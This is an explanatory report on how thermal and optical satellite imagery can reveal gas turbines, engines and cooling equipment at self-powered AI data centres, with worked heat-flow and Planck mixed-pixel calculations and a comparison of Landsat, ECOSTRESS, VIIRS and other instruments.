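# Thermal and optical imagery of turbines, engines and waste heat at AI compute sites

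## What is there to see at a compute site that makes its own power?

An AI data centre is a group of buildings whose computers train and run AI models. The largest need as much electricity as a big city, and until recently nearly all of them bought it from the public grid. Some now make their own with gas turbines or gas engines, either beside the computer buildings or a short distance away. The industry calls this power "behind the meter" because the generators are on the customer's side of the meter that measures electricity from the grid. Grid records are therefore a poor guide to how much electricity these sites use.

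Images from satellites, aircraft and drones can supply some of the missing information, because generators and cooling equipment are big, stand outdoors and give off heat when they run. An ordinary photograph can show which machines a site has, and a thermal image, which records infrared radiation, can sometimes show which of them are warm.

### How common on-site generation has become

Developers build their own power plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A connection can take seven years in northern Virginia's data-centre district, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by the market intelligence firm Cleanview of 59 self-powered projects. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set the pattern in 2024 when it trucked mobile gas generators into Memphis, Tennessee, and had its first computers running about four months after site work began. Many owners intend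 their plant as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that such plants may keep running long afterwards for economic reasons.

By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 gas plants for US data centres, totalling more than 115 GW. Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The growth is recent, since Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put the worldwide operating total at 2 GW in March.

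Estimates of the generating capacity planned for data centers differ. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that catalogues power plants, counted 189 GW of gas power in development in the US in August, as Martos reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. BloombergNEF's November figure is 181 GW worldwide, including 165 GW in the US, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) cautions that this is not a forecast of what will be built. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count only binding equipment orders in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* and get 75 GW.

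The totals for plants under construction look closer, but they depend heavily on the definition. Global Energy Monitor's November figure was 16.9 GW, while Thomas's mid-2026 table listed 1.1 GW. Another passage of the same survey counted projects with any part of the campus under construction, which gave about 7.8 GW for 2027 alone. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June. From a base of 1.1 GW, that would be less than 5 GW, under a third of Global Energy Monitor's figure, so the two counts presumably start including plants at different stages of construction.

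### The machines

The computers stand in data halls, in cabinets called racks. One standard AI rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. It draws over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which takes it outdoors.

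The last step, called heat rejection, needs rows of equipment outside the halls or on their roofs. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with fans that pull outside air across its hot coils. A water-cooled chiller sends the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. A dry cooler is in effect a large radiator with fans and no refrigeration.

Gas turbines supplied essentially all of the 2 GW that Thomas found operating in mid-2026. A gas turbine compresses air and burns gas in it, and the hot mixture spins blades that drive a generator. In a simple-cycle turbine, the exhaust goes straight up a stack. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, which gets more electricity from the same gas, but few data-centre developers have chosen one. Holbrook and colleagues sort the turbines into industrial machines in the tens of megawatts, "aeroderivatives"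 (repackaged jet engines) of 30 to 115 MW, and heavy-duty machines of roughly 400 MW. The TM2500, a trailer-mounted aeroderivative of which xAI has used dozens, produces about 34.5 MW and is 28 metres long, 3 metres wide and 8 metres high. Its maker, GE Vernova, says installation takes about 14 days.

Reciprocating engines are piston engines that each drive a generator. High-speed models produce roughly 0.5 to 4.5 MW and medium-speed models 5 to 20 MW. These engines have become the usual substitute for turbines, which are sold out into the 2030s. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines.

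How a site looks from above depends much on which machines it uses. At Stargate Abilene, another OpenAI campus in Texas, ten turbines supply 360 MW. Meta's data centre in El Paso is to get 366 MW from 813 engines of 450 kW each. A few developers have instead ordered fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle plans 2.45 GW of them in New Mexico, and a search for turbine stacks would miss that plant.

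Other equipment on the site can confuse a count of its main generators. Backup diesels are engines too, but they run only in tests and emergencies, largely because US air-pollution rules make longer use impractical. Plans for one data centre in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of them. Batteries in boxes the size of shipping containers smooth the sudden swings in load that AI training causes, but generate no power. Even an off-grid campus will have a substation or something like it, because it needs transformers and switchgear to move power from its generators to its halls. A grid substation nearby is weak evidence that a site uses grid power. Meta's gas plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, will work as an electrical island although it stands within a few hundred feet of a large utility substation.

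### Where the heat goes

A simple-cycle plant that delivers 100 MW of electricity at 36% efficiency burns fuel at a rate of 100 ÷ 0.36, or about 278 MW. The other 178 MW leaves the plant as heat. GE's fact sheet *TM2500* (2021) gives a similar efficiency, 36.6%, for its trailer-mounted unit.

Nearly all of the waste heat goes up the stacks. *Titan 130*, Solar Turbines' product page for a turbine common at these sites, gives the figures needed to check this. The turbine generates 16.53 MW and needs 10,160 kJ of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so it uses 46.7 MW of fuel and produces 30.1 MW of waste heat. It emits about 56 kg of exhaust per second at 490 °C. Exhaust gas releases roughly 1.1 kJ per kilogram for each degree it cools, so cooling to an outside temperature of 15 °C releases 56 × 1.1 × 475 kJ per second, or about 29 MW. Only about 1 MW leaves through the casing, the lubricating oil and everything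 else.

The 100 MW of electricity also becomes heat. Computers turn practically all the power they use into heat, and the chillers, pumps and fans draw on the same 100 MW. Almost all of this heat leaves through the heat-rejection equipment, so the site as a whole sheds the full 278 MW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that a real site of about this size, run by Vantage Data Centers in Sterling, Virginia, has been powered entirely by eight Titan 130 turbines since September 2025. Together the turbines can generate 132 MW.

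Engines release their waste heat differently, because cooling water carries much of it out of the engine block. *Industrial Diesel Generator Set*, the data sheet for a large backup diesel in a UK data-centre permit file, lists 1,920 kW of heat going into the coolant and only 140 kW radiating from the machine itself. The coolant leaves the engine at 85 °C and gives up its heat in radiators. Gas engines work the same way. The engine column below uses illustrative round figures of 42% efficiency and an even split of waste heat between exhaust and cooling.

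| Heat flow in MW | Turbine plant, 100 MW at 36% | Engine plant, 100 MW at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 278 | 238 |
| Leaves with the exhaust | about 170 | about 69 |
| Leaves by radiators, oil coolers and casings | about 8 | about 69 |
| Leaves by the data halls' cooling equipment | 100 | 100 |

A turbine plant releases most of its heat through a few very hot stacks, while an engine plant releases much of it through warm radiators that cover far more ground. The data halls release their heat at even lower temperatures, and where they use cooling towers, much of that heat leaves as water vapour, so there is little warm surface to see.

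The hot power plant can also be some distance from the warm data centre. Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre, gets its power from a gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) puts the data centre's computing demand at nearly 1 GW. If the plant meets that demand at 36% efficiency, it releases close to 1.8 GW of heat in Mississippi, and the data centre releases about 1 GW in Tennessee.

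### How an image records it

An image's resolution, or ground sample distance, is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A TM2500 trailer is more than ninety pixels long at 30 cm, but at 100 m it shares a single pixel with the neighbouring trailers and the gravel around them. Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's chances to image the same place. Tasking means ordering a satellite to point at a chosen spot instead of waiting for a survey satellite to pass over on its fixed schedule.

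Thermal sensors work in bands of infrared light, which has longer wavelengths than the eye can see. Shortwave infrared covers roughly 1.4 to 3 micrometres, mid-wave 3 to 5 and longwave 8 to 14. Hotter objects emit most strongly at shorter wavelengths. Emission from a surface at 490 °C, the Titan's exhaust temperature, peaks near 3.8 micrometres, in the mid-wave band, while emission from a roof at 30 °C peaks near 9.6, in the longwave band.

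A sensor measures radiation, and analysts convert the reading into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off that much radiation. Real surfaces give off only a fraction of what a perfect emitter would at the same temperature, and this fraction is their emissivity. Bare metal has low emissivity, so a hot steel duct can look much cooler than it is.

### Four questions for one picture

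An analyst may want to know whether the site has generating equipment, whether that equipment is running, how large it is, and whether it powers AI computing. Analysts can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Imagery most easily shows whether engines or turbines are present. Thomas could see 18 of 32 planned engines in satellite images of a site in New Albany, Ohio, in May 2026. In August, another image showed four finished blocks of gas engines at a data centre in West Jordan, Utah. The plant had started up with almost no press coverage, although it is among the largest of its kind in operation.

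Some of the turbines at a site may be idle. xAI had 69 turbines at Southaven by August 2026, with a combined capacity of 1,771 MW. Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution from orbit, to track the plant's nitrogen oxides, pollutants that form when gas burns. Emissions rose later than installed capacity did, so they infer that only some of the turbines were running. Idle turbines should also become more common as bridge plants get their grid connections. Holbrook and colleagues cite Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, as one that has gone from bridge power to a grid connection.

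A site's size can refer to its generating capacity, its facility power or its IT capacity. Nameplate capacity is a generator's maximum electrical output under standard conditions. Hot weather lowers that output, and GE lists up to 37 MW for the TM2500 but 32 MW on a 30 °C day. Owners also install spare machines so that one failure does not stop the computers. The 1,771 MW of generators at Southaven serve a computing load of just under 1,000 MW. For the US as a whole, Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity, which counts only the computing equipment, by the end of 2026. Cleanview's figure for generators is 4.9 GW. Facility power, which is the use of the whole site including cooling, falls between IT capacity and generating capacity. Installed capacity is therefore an upper limit on consumption at a site with no grid supply, and actual use may be well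 below it.

The hardest thing to tell from an image is whether the power is used for AI. The same kinds of turbines can feed a factory or the public grid, and at Southaven the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, runs a power plant about 1.5 km north of xAI's. Epoch AI points out that a building with large banks of chillers is probably a data centre, but even at known sites it is often unclear who uses the computers inside. That information usually has to come from permits, leases and company filings.

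## How does a hot exhaust stack or cooling fan register in a thermal pixel?

A running turbine heats its stack, so a thermal image should show which turbines are on. But a stack opening is only a few metres across, while a pixel from a public thermal satellite is tens of metres or more wide, so the sensor records a blend of hot metal and ordinary ground. How well the stack stands out depends mostly on the wavelength. Cooling equipment covers plenty of ground but is hard to distinguish because it is only slightly warmer than its surroundings.

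### Planck's law and the mixed pixel

Planck's law gives the radiation from a perfect emitter at each wavelength:

L(λ, T) = (c₁ ÷ λ⁵) ÷ (exp(c₂ ÷ λT) − 1)

Here L is the radiance, the power that each square metre of surface emits in a given direction, measured in watts per square metre per steradian per micrometre (called "units" below). The wavelength λ is in micrometres, and the temperature T is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constants c₁ and c₂ are 1.191 × 10⁸ and 14,388.

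At short wavelengths, the exponential term makes radiance rise very steeply with temperature. The table compares metal at 500 °C with ground at 17 °C.

| Wavelength | Metal at 500 °C | Ground at 17 °C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 micrometres (shortwave) | 490 | 0.0004 | 1.3 million |
| 3.8 micrometres (mid-wave) | 1,130 | 0.32 | 3,500 |
| 10.9 micrometres (longwave) | 171 | 8.3 | 21 |

If the hot object fills a share f of the pixel, the sensor receives

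pixel radiance = f × L(hot) + (1 − f) × L

Analysts then invert Planck's law to convert the pixel's combined radiance into a brightness temperature. Because the pixel averages radiance rather than temperature, a small hot object raises this value more than its share of the pixel's area suggests, especially at short wavelengths.

### One stack at 500 °C

This example uses a round stack opening 3 m wide, with an area of 7.07 m². The size is realistic because the exhaust of a Titan 130, the turbine at Vantage's Virginia site, would leave it at about 17 m per second. The example assumes that the visible metal is at 500 °C and the ground at 17 °C, that both are perfect emitters, and that the air absorbs no radiation. The results are theoretical upper bounds for a stack of this size and temperature.

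A 100 m pixel covers 10,000 m², so the fraction filled by the stack, f, is 0.00071. At 10.9 micrometres, the stack adds 0.00071 × (171 − 8.3), or 0.115 units of radiance. Ground near 17 °C gains 0.131 units per kelvin of warming, so the pixel looks 0.115 ÷ 0.131, or about 0.9 K, warmer. In a 70 m pixel, f is 0.00144 and the rise is about 1.8 K.

Sensors can register changes that small. The noise-equivalent temperature difference, the change that produces a signal equal to the sensor's own noise, was already 0.12 K on the weather satellite NOAA-6. Matson and Dozier (1981) used that satellite to locate steel mills in *Identification of Subresolution High Temperature Sources Using a Thermal IR Sensor*. But neighbouring patches of gravel, grass and roof commonly differ by several kelvins, so a rise of 0.9 K in one pixel of one image is weak evidence of a stack. Ten stacks together would raise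 the reading of a 100 m pixel by about 8.5 K, and trailer-mounted turbines can stand close enough together for that.

The same single stack raises a 100 m pixel by about 31 K at 3.8 micrometres. A pixel 3.5 m wide covers 12.25 m², and the stack opening fills 58% of it if the opening lies entirely within the pixel. The mid-wave brightness temperature of that pixel would be about 420 °C, unless the sensor reached its maximum reading first.

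At 2.2 micrometres, a daytime pixel also contains reflected sunlight. The stack fills a fraction f = 0.0079 of a 30 m pixel and adds 0.0079 × 490, or about 3.8 units. Sunlight delivers about 80 watts per square metre per micrometre at this wavelength. With the sun 50° above the horizon, ground that reflects a fifth of it returns 0.2 × 80 × 0.77 ÷ π, or 3.9 units. The stack therefore roughly doubles the pixel's brightness by day, but a patch of pale concrete might do the same. At night the ground emits only 0.0004 units, so the stack's contribution is about ten thousand times larger.

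Real sensors cannot detect a signal as faint as the ground's at this wavelength, but they are sensitive enough to detect the stack. In *A spatial and spectral Analysis of the Sentinel-2 nighttime Image* (2026), Dingemanse, Cerra and colleagues estimated a night detection limit of about 0.08 units for the shortwave bands of Sentinel-2, a European survey satellite. The stack would add 8.7 units to one of the satellite's 20 m shortwave pixels, over a hundred times that limit. However, Sentinel-2 has taken only one night image over land, in 2015.

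Shortwave detection also depends heavily on how hot the visible metal really is:

| Temperature of visible metal | Rise at 10.9 micrometres, 100 m pixel | Rise at 3.8 micrometres, 100 m pixel | Added at 2.2 micrometres, 30 m pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 °C | 0.9 K | 31 K | 3.8 units |
| 300 °C | 0.4 K | 8 K | 0.2 units |
| 100 °C | 0.08 K | 0.3 K | 0.0004 units |

Cooling the metal from 500 to 300 °C halves the longwave signal but cuts the shortwave one by a factor of nineteen.

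### Why a real stack is dimmer

Satellites barely register a turbine's exhaust gas, although it carries almost all of the waste heat. A gas emits only at the wavelengths it absorbs. The main emitters in turbine exhaust are carbon dioxide and water vapour, which are also in the air between the ground and the satellite. Designers choose sensor bands where these gases absorb little, so that the satellite can image the ground. The exhaust is nearly transparent in those bands too, so it emits little in them even when it is hot.

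Furnace engineers use the same effect to see through flames. Zheng, Sun and colleagues built a camera that images boiler parts through the flames by admitting only 3.80 to 4.05 micrometres (*Research on Through-Flame Imaging Using Mid-Wave Infrared Camera Based on Flame Filter*). The camera maker FLIR describes a 3.9-micrometre filter for inspecting the tubes inside a furnace. *Analyzing the influence of combustion gas on a gas turbine* proposes similar wavelengths for measuring the temperature of turbine blades through combustion gas. However, a camera that admits the whole mid-wave band, including the region near 4.3 micrometres where carbon dioxide emits strongly, can record the plume itself from an aircraft or drone, with little air in between.

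The heat a satellite can record comes from the metal inside the stack, which is cooler than the gas because it loses heat to the sky and the outside air. The satellite also needs a clear view of this metal, but many stacks contain silencers, whose sound-absorbing panels can hide the hottest parts further down. A bend or a rain cap can block the view completely. From 30° off vertical, the opening looks 13% smaller, and the line of sight meets the far wall within about 5 m of the top, where the metal is likely to be coolest.

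The heat-recovery boilers of a combined-cycle plant remove most of the signal because they can cool the exhaust to around 100 °C. A stack at that temperature is practically invisible in a large pixel, even with the turbine at full power (see the last row of the table). An image without hot stacks is therefore poor evidence that a plant is idle, unless the analyst knows that the same stacks were visible on other dates.

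Emissivity matters less inside the stack than outside it. Radiation inside a deep opening bounces between the walls before it escapes, so the opening behaves almost like a perfect emitter even if the metal does not. Exposed ducts and casings lack this effect, and they also reflect the cold sky. For example, suppose a bare metal duct at 60 °C has an emissivity of 0.2 and sits under a clear sky with a brightness temperature of −43 °C. At 10.9 micrometres, the duct emits 0.2 × 15.0 units of radiation and reflects 0.8 × 2.5 units from the sky. The total of 5.0 units corresponds to a brightness temperature of −12 °C, so the hot duct looks colder than the ground around it. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, an entry in a catalogue of satellite missions, includes a night image from a test flight over Birkenhead, England, in which several buildings look dark, most likely because they have metal roofs that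 reflect the sky in the same way.

### Recovering size and temperature from two bands

A large warm object and a small hot one can produce the same reading in a single band. In NOAA's *Satellite Identification of Surface Radiant Temperature Fields of Subpixel Resolution* (1980), Jeff Dozier solved this problem by using two bands. The analyst takes the background temperature from neighbouring pixels and writes the mixing equation once for each band. A computer can then solve the two equations for the two unknowns, the hot object's temperature and its share of the pixel.

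In Dozier's worked example, the background is at 285 K, and the pixel reads 325 K in the mid-wave band and 307 K in the longwave band. The only combination that fits both readings is an object at 371 K filling 20% of the pixel.

Matson and Dozier applied the method to a night image of Detroit with pixels 1.1 km wide. Three steelmaking areas looked 24 to 26 K warmer at 3.8 micrometres than at 11 micrometres, compared with a usual difference of 1 to 1.5 K. The equations gave the hot sources in these areas temperatures of 463 to 521 K and sizes of roughly 5,000 to 16,000 m². For a gas flare in the Middle East, they gave 790 K and about 800 m².

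Those sources were far bigger than a turbine stack. In a 1.1 km pixel, the 3 m opening would add about 0.45 K in the mid-wave band and 0.007 K in the longwave band, well below the sensor's noise. Smaller pixels strengthen the signal, but the method then becomes very sensitive to the assumed background temperature. If an analyst with a 100 m pixel in both bands assumes the ground is 1 K colder than it is, the equations give a source of about 27 m² at 340 °C instead of 7 m² at 500 °C. If the assumed temperature is 1 K too warm, the assumed ground is brighter in the longwave band than the whole pixel, and the equations have no valid solution.

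Peterson and Wang, in *A sub-pixel-based calculation of fire radiative power from MODIS observations*, tested a two-band method on wildfires recorded by MODIS, a NASA instrument with 1 km pixels. A 1 K error in the longwave background temperature could change the calculated fire area tenfold or more. In the Texas fires of September 2011, the method failed for 17.6% of the fire pixels because the surroundings looked warmer than the fire pixels. Misaligned bands, sensor noise and wrong assumptions about the air also add error.

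The estimate of total radiated power is more reliable than the estimates of size and temperature, because errors in those two tend to partly offset each other. When Peterson and Wang replaced a standard humid atmosphere with the drier one that weather balloons had measured, calculated fire areas changed by 69% on average but radiated power by only 21%. Similarly, the misjudged stack's calculated area is nearly four times too large, but its radiated power is only about 50% too high.

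Night images in the shortwave bands avoid the background problem, since the ground emits almost nothing there. Nightfire, a system run by the Colorado School of Mines, uses such images from VIIRS, an instrument on US weather satellites that covers the whole Earth every night. It fits Planck curves to readings in several bands. The position of the curve's peak gives the source's temperature, and the peak's height gives its area (Elvidge 2025, *VIIRS Nightfire (VNF)*). The latest version can separate a hotter and a cooler source in one pixel.

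*Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (2023) used eleven years of these data to catalogue about 20,000 industrial heat sources. Two-thirds are flares at oil and gas fields, burning at 1,600 to 2,000 K. A turbine stack at 773 K would be near the lower end of the system's range, since the coolest temperature recovered in *VIIRS Nightfire* was 600 K.

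Nightfire needs a detection in at least two bands to calculate a temperature, and cooler stacks may be detectable in only one. With Sentinel-2's detection limit and 20 m pixels, metal at 500 °C would be detectable at both 1.6 and 2.2 micrometres. At 300 °C it would be detectable only at 2.2, so an analyst could tell that something hot was there but not its temperature or size. Weak signals can also give unreliable temperatures. Dingemanse and colleagues calculated temperatures of 820 and 940 K for two cement works in the United Arab Emirates from Sentinel-2's night image. Data from EnMAP, a newer German satellite, gave mostly 600 to 1,000 K for the same works, but several faint pixels came out above 2,000 K. Neither cement works was in the Nightfire catalogue, presumably because Nightfire's pixels are too large.

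### Cooling fans and the missing megawatts

The fans on top of a row of dry coolers or air-cooled chillers form a fan deck. The warm air that the fans blow upward is as transparent as the exhaust gas, so a thermal sensor records the fan blades, the guards and whatever it can view of the coils below. Suppose that these surfaces are 10 K warmer than their surroundings, at 300 K instead of 290 K, with an emissivity of 0.95. The Stefan–Boltzmann law, which adds up Planck's law over all wavelengths, gives the extra radiation:

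0.95 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (300⁴ − 290⁴) = about 55 watts per square metre

The air carries away far more heat than the radiation does. If it rises through the deck at 2 m/s and is 10 K warmer than when it entered, it removes 24,000 watts per square metre (1.2 kg/m³ × 2 m/s × 1,000 J/(kg·K) × 10 K). The radiation therefore accounts for about 0.2% of the heat.

The deck can still be visible because it is big. At 24 kW per square metre, a 100 MW load needs about 4,200 m² of deck. If all of it fell within one 100 m pixel, it would cover 42% of the pixel and raise the longwave reading by about 4 K, more than four times as much as the stack. A real site spreads its coolers over several pixels, so each one warms less.

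An analyst cannot convert that warming directly into megawatts, because operators can remove the same heat in different ways. Doubling the airflow to 4 m per second halves the air's temperature rise to 5 K. If the visible surfaces warm and cool with the air, the extra radiation also falls by about half, even though the computers use the same power. Running more coolers at lower output has a similar effect. To estimate power from brightness, an analyst would need to know the airflow, the surface material and the area of equipment in use, and a thermal image gives none of these directly.

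An engine plant's radiators receive coolant at about 85 °C, so they should be easier to detect than cooling towers, which have little warm surface. A surface 40 K above its surroundings radiates about 260 watts per square metre more than they do. A cooling tower's vapour can condense into a white plume visible in an ordinary photograph, but only in the right weather. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* therefore uses local temperature and humidity to decide whether a plume should be visible.

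The conversion fails for stacks as well. The 3 m opening radiates about 20 kW per square metre, or 0.14 MW in total, while the exhaust of a Titan 130 carries away about 29 MW. The "radiant heat" that Nightfire reports in megawatts for each source covers only the radiated part. For a turbine like this one, that would be about 0.5% of the heat in the exhaust, and the share would change with any silencer, bend or boiler in the exhaust path.

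### Sunlight, weather and time of day

Sunlight swamps small hot sources in the shortwave band, as the stack calculation showed. In the mid-wave band, ground that reflects a tenth of the sunlight returns about 0.27 units, close to the 0.32 it emits. For this reason Matson and Dozier used only night images, whereas eoPortal describes mid-wave imaging as possible at any hour. Pixel size explains the difference. A 500 °C stack adds about 650 units to a 3.5 m pixel, so sunlight hardly matters there, but it adds less than 0.01 to a 1.1 km pixel. Sunlight can obscure fan decks even in small pixels, because 10 K of warming adds only 0.18 units and a slightly paler roof would change the signal by more.

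Reflected sunlight is negligible in the longwave band, but the sun heats dark roofs and asphalt by tens of kelvins, far more than cooling equipment warms its own surfaces. The best time to look for a fan deck is late at night, when most of that heat has gone. Even then, water can stay warm without any machinery heating it. Small lakes look bright in the night image of Birkenhead because water cools more slowly than land, and a storage pond at a data centre could look warm for the same reason.

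Night imaging is limited at far northern sites around midsummer, when nights are never properly dark. Nightfire misses many sources in Russia, Canada and northern Europe from May to July. Cloud can hide a site in any season because it is largely opaque in the thermal bands, according to eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*. Sites in monsoon regions can go unobserved for weeks.

Humid air weakens the signal even under a clear sky. Peterson and Wang calculated that typical humid summer air lets through 96% of the radiation at 4 micrometres and 87% at 11 micrometres, compared with 98% and 93% for dry air. In humid air the stack's 0.9 K signal would shrink to about 0.8 K, and a slanted view would reduce it further because the radiation would pass through more air.

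Wind cools exposed surfaces, so a fan deck or radiator can look cooler on a windy night at the same load. Wind has less effect on the inside of a stack, where the exhaust keeps the metal hot. A change in a fan deck's brightness between two dates may therefore come from the weather rather than the computing load. Comparing the deck with unheated roofs in the same two images removes part of that error, but wind and fan speed also affect the deck in ways that don't show up on an unheated roof.

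## What can Landsat, ECOSTRESS and other public satellites pick up?

Several governments publish free infrared satellite images, and the archives go back years, so an analyst can look at a compute site on dates before anyone had a reason to order a picture of it. But engineers designed these satellites to study land, oceans and weather, and most of their pixels are far wider than a turbine.

The table compares the main instruments. Its last row is SDGSAT-1, a Chinese research satellite with the smallest thermal pixels of the group.

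| Instrument | Bands (micrometres) | Native pixel | Thermal noise near 300 K | Revisit | Local overpass time | Night images | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9, thermal | 10.6–11.2 and 11.5–12.5 | 100 m | 0.07 K (Landsat 9) | 16 days each, 8 together | about 10:12 a.m. | on request, about 10 p.m. | both operating, June 2026 |
| Landsat 8 and 9, shortwave | 1.6 and 2.2 | 30 m | no thermal band | same | same | on request | same |
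| ECOSTRESS | five between 8 and 12.5 | 70 m | about 0.1 K (design) | about 4 days | varies | yes | operating, August 2026 |
| ASTER | five between 8 and 12 | 90 m | 0.3 K or less (design) | 16 days | about 10:30 a.m. | by scheduling | listed as operating, spring 2026 |
| Sentinel-2, shortwave | 1.6 and 2.2 | 20 m | no thermal band | 5 days | about 10:30 a.m. | one over land, in 2015 | operating, 2026 |
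| VIIRS | several from 0.7 to 12 | about 750 m, some bands 375 m | under 0.1 K (longwave) | twice a day | about 1:30 a.m. and p.m. | every night | operating, late 2025 |
| SDGSAT-1 | three between 8 and 12.5 | 30 m | 0.03 to 0.08 K | 11 days | about 9:30 a.m. | yes, evening | images published in 2024 |

*Satellite Thermal Imaging for Solar Infrastructure Assessment* (Friedland and Holloway, 2026) gives most of the figures for Landsat, ASTER and Sentinel-2. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) confirms that both Landsats are working, and *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (Dehkordi, 2025) gives the VIIRS overpass times.

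Landsat's thermal images are easy to misread because their 30 m pixels contain no more detail than the original 100 m data. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the satellites, resamples the data to 30 m so that the thermal bands line up with the others.

Sensor noise rarely limits detection, because uneven ground temperatures hide a stack long before noise does. USGS's *ECCOE Landsat Quarterly Calibration and Validation Report* for late 2025 lists Landsat 9's noise as 0.07 K, less than a tenth of the 0.9 K that one 500 °C stack would add to a 100 m pixel. Stacks won't saturate the sensor either, because it would take about 145 of them in one pixel to reach the main thermal band's limit of about 25 W/(m² sr µm), the radiance of a whole pixel at 108 °C.

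### Overpass times and night images

Landsat, Sentinel-2 and Terra (the NASA satellite that carries ASTER) are in sun-synchronous orbits, so each passes over a given site at nearly the same local time, in mid-morning, when the sun has already begun to heat roofs and gravel. A plant that runs only for the evening peak would therefore look idle in every routine image.

ECOSTRESS is different because it is mounted on the International Space Station. The station's orbit is 407 km high and tilted 51.6° to the equator, according to *ISS ECOSTRESS*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database. An orbit with that height and tilt turns by about 6° a day relative to the sun, so passes over a site come about 24 minutes earlier each day and shift through a full 24 hours in about 60 days.

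ECOSTRESS can image a site before dawn, when the ground is coolest, but only in weeks when the International Space Station passes over at that hour, and only if the sky is clear. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) gives an average revisit of four days, so there may be only a few usable pre-dawn images in each cycle. Images taken at different hours are hard to compare because the ground warms and cools between them. The station never flies far enough north for ECOSTRESS to cover Scandinavia.

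Landsat's instruments stay on as it crosses the night side of the Earth during half of each orbit. USGS normally doesn't record those passes, but it accepts special requests. The project scientist, Christopher Crawford, judges each request by whether it advances the science mission and serves users. He has approved repeated night imaging of volcanoes and wildfires, and he regularly receives requests to monitor plants that liquefy natural gas. A request to monitor gas turbines would be similar. The images go into the public archive, so the requester doesn't get exclusive use of them.

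Landsat's night pass comes at about 10 p.m., when roofs and asphalt may still hold some of the day's heat. That heat can make cooling equipment harder to pick out, but it hardly affects how a hot stack appears in the shortwave bands. A USGS researcher who maps hot springs in Yellowstone found that winter is the best season because cold ground gives the most contrast. Fan decks should also stand out most in winter.

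Much of this equipment is old; ASTER has been in orbit since 1999. A fault stopped Landsat 9's imaging for six days in October 2025. In January 2026 NASA was looking for outside partners to help keep ageing space-station instruments and satellites running, according to AIAA's *NASA Seeks External Partners to Help Extend Earth Science Missions* (2026). NASA's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026) reports that ECOSTRESS collects more than 230 scenes a day and that in April its team presented a proposal to extend the mission. ECOSTRESS was still in use in August, when NASA issued *ECOSTRESS Version 3 Level 1 Data Products Released* (2026).

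Planned replacements would help only a little. The European LSTM and French-Indian TRISHNA missions aim for thermal pixels of roughly 50 to 60 m. One 500 °C stack would add about 3.5 K to a 50 m pixel, still too little to stand out from ordinary ground. USGS scientists also expect a Landsat 10 to continue the thermal record, according to *Enhancements To The USGS Landsat Level 2 Surface Temperature And Emissivity Product*, an abstract reposted by earthstuff.

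### Matching the satellite to the heat source

A single stack opening should be easiest to detect at night in Landsat's shortwave bands. In the 2.2-micrometre band, a stack at 500 °C would give its pixel a signal of 3.8 units at night, more than twice the 1.7 units that USGS gives as typical in daytime.

Daytime shortwave images can help reveal very hot stacks, even against bright sunlit concrete, because an analyst can compare two bands. Sunlit ground is normally darker at 2.2 micrometres than at 1.6, with typical USGS values of 1.7 and 4.0 units respectively. A 500 °C stack would add about 8.7 units at 2.2 micrometres to one of Sentinel-2's 20 m pixels, but only 1.9 at 1.6. The pixel's totals would then be about 10.4 and 5.9 units, a reversal that pale concrete cannot produce. With metal at 300 °C, the totals would be about 2.2 and 4.0, well within the range of ordinary surfaces. Analysts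 could therefore use Sentinel-2 to check for very hot, unobstructed stacks every five days, but a negative result would mean little.

Larger pixels are useful for a cluster of stacks because one pixel can hold several. If the stacks stand 10 m apart in a row, seven fit inside one ECOSTRESS pixel and would raise its measured temperature by about 12 K. VIIRS has coarser pixels but also a mid-wave band, where hot metal stands out better. Ten stacks at 500 °C would raise the measured temperature of a 375 m VIIRS pixel by about 25 K, or by about 6 K at 300 °C. These figures are upper bounds, but together with its nightly passes they make VIIRS the best public candidate for following a large turbine plant over time.

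A cooling yard emits almost nothing in the shortwave bands, so detecting it requires a longwave sensor and a night image. If the fan decks for a 100 MW load fell entirely within one ECOSTRESS pixel, they would raise its temperature by about 8 K, twice the rise for Landsat. A gigawatt site would fill eight or nine ECOSTRESS pixels and be easier to pick out, because no single odd patch of ground could explain the warmth in all of them.

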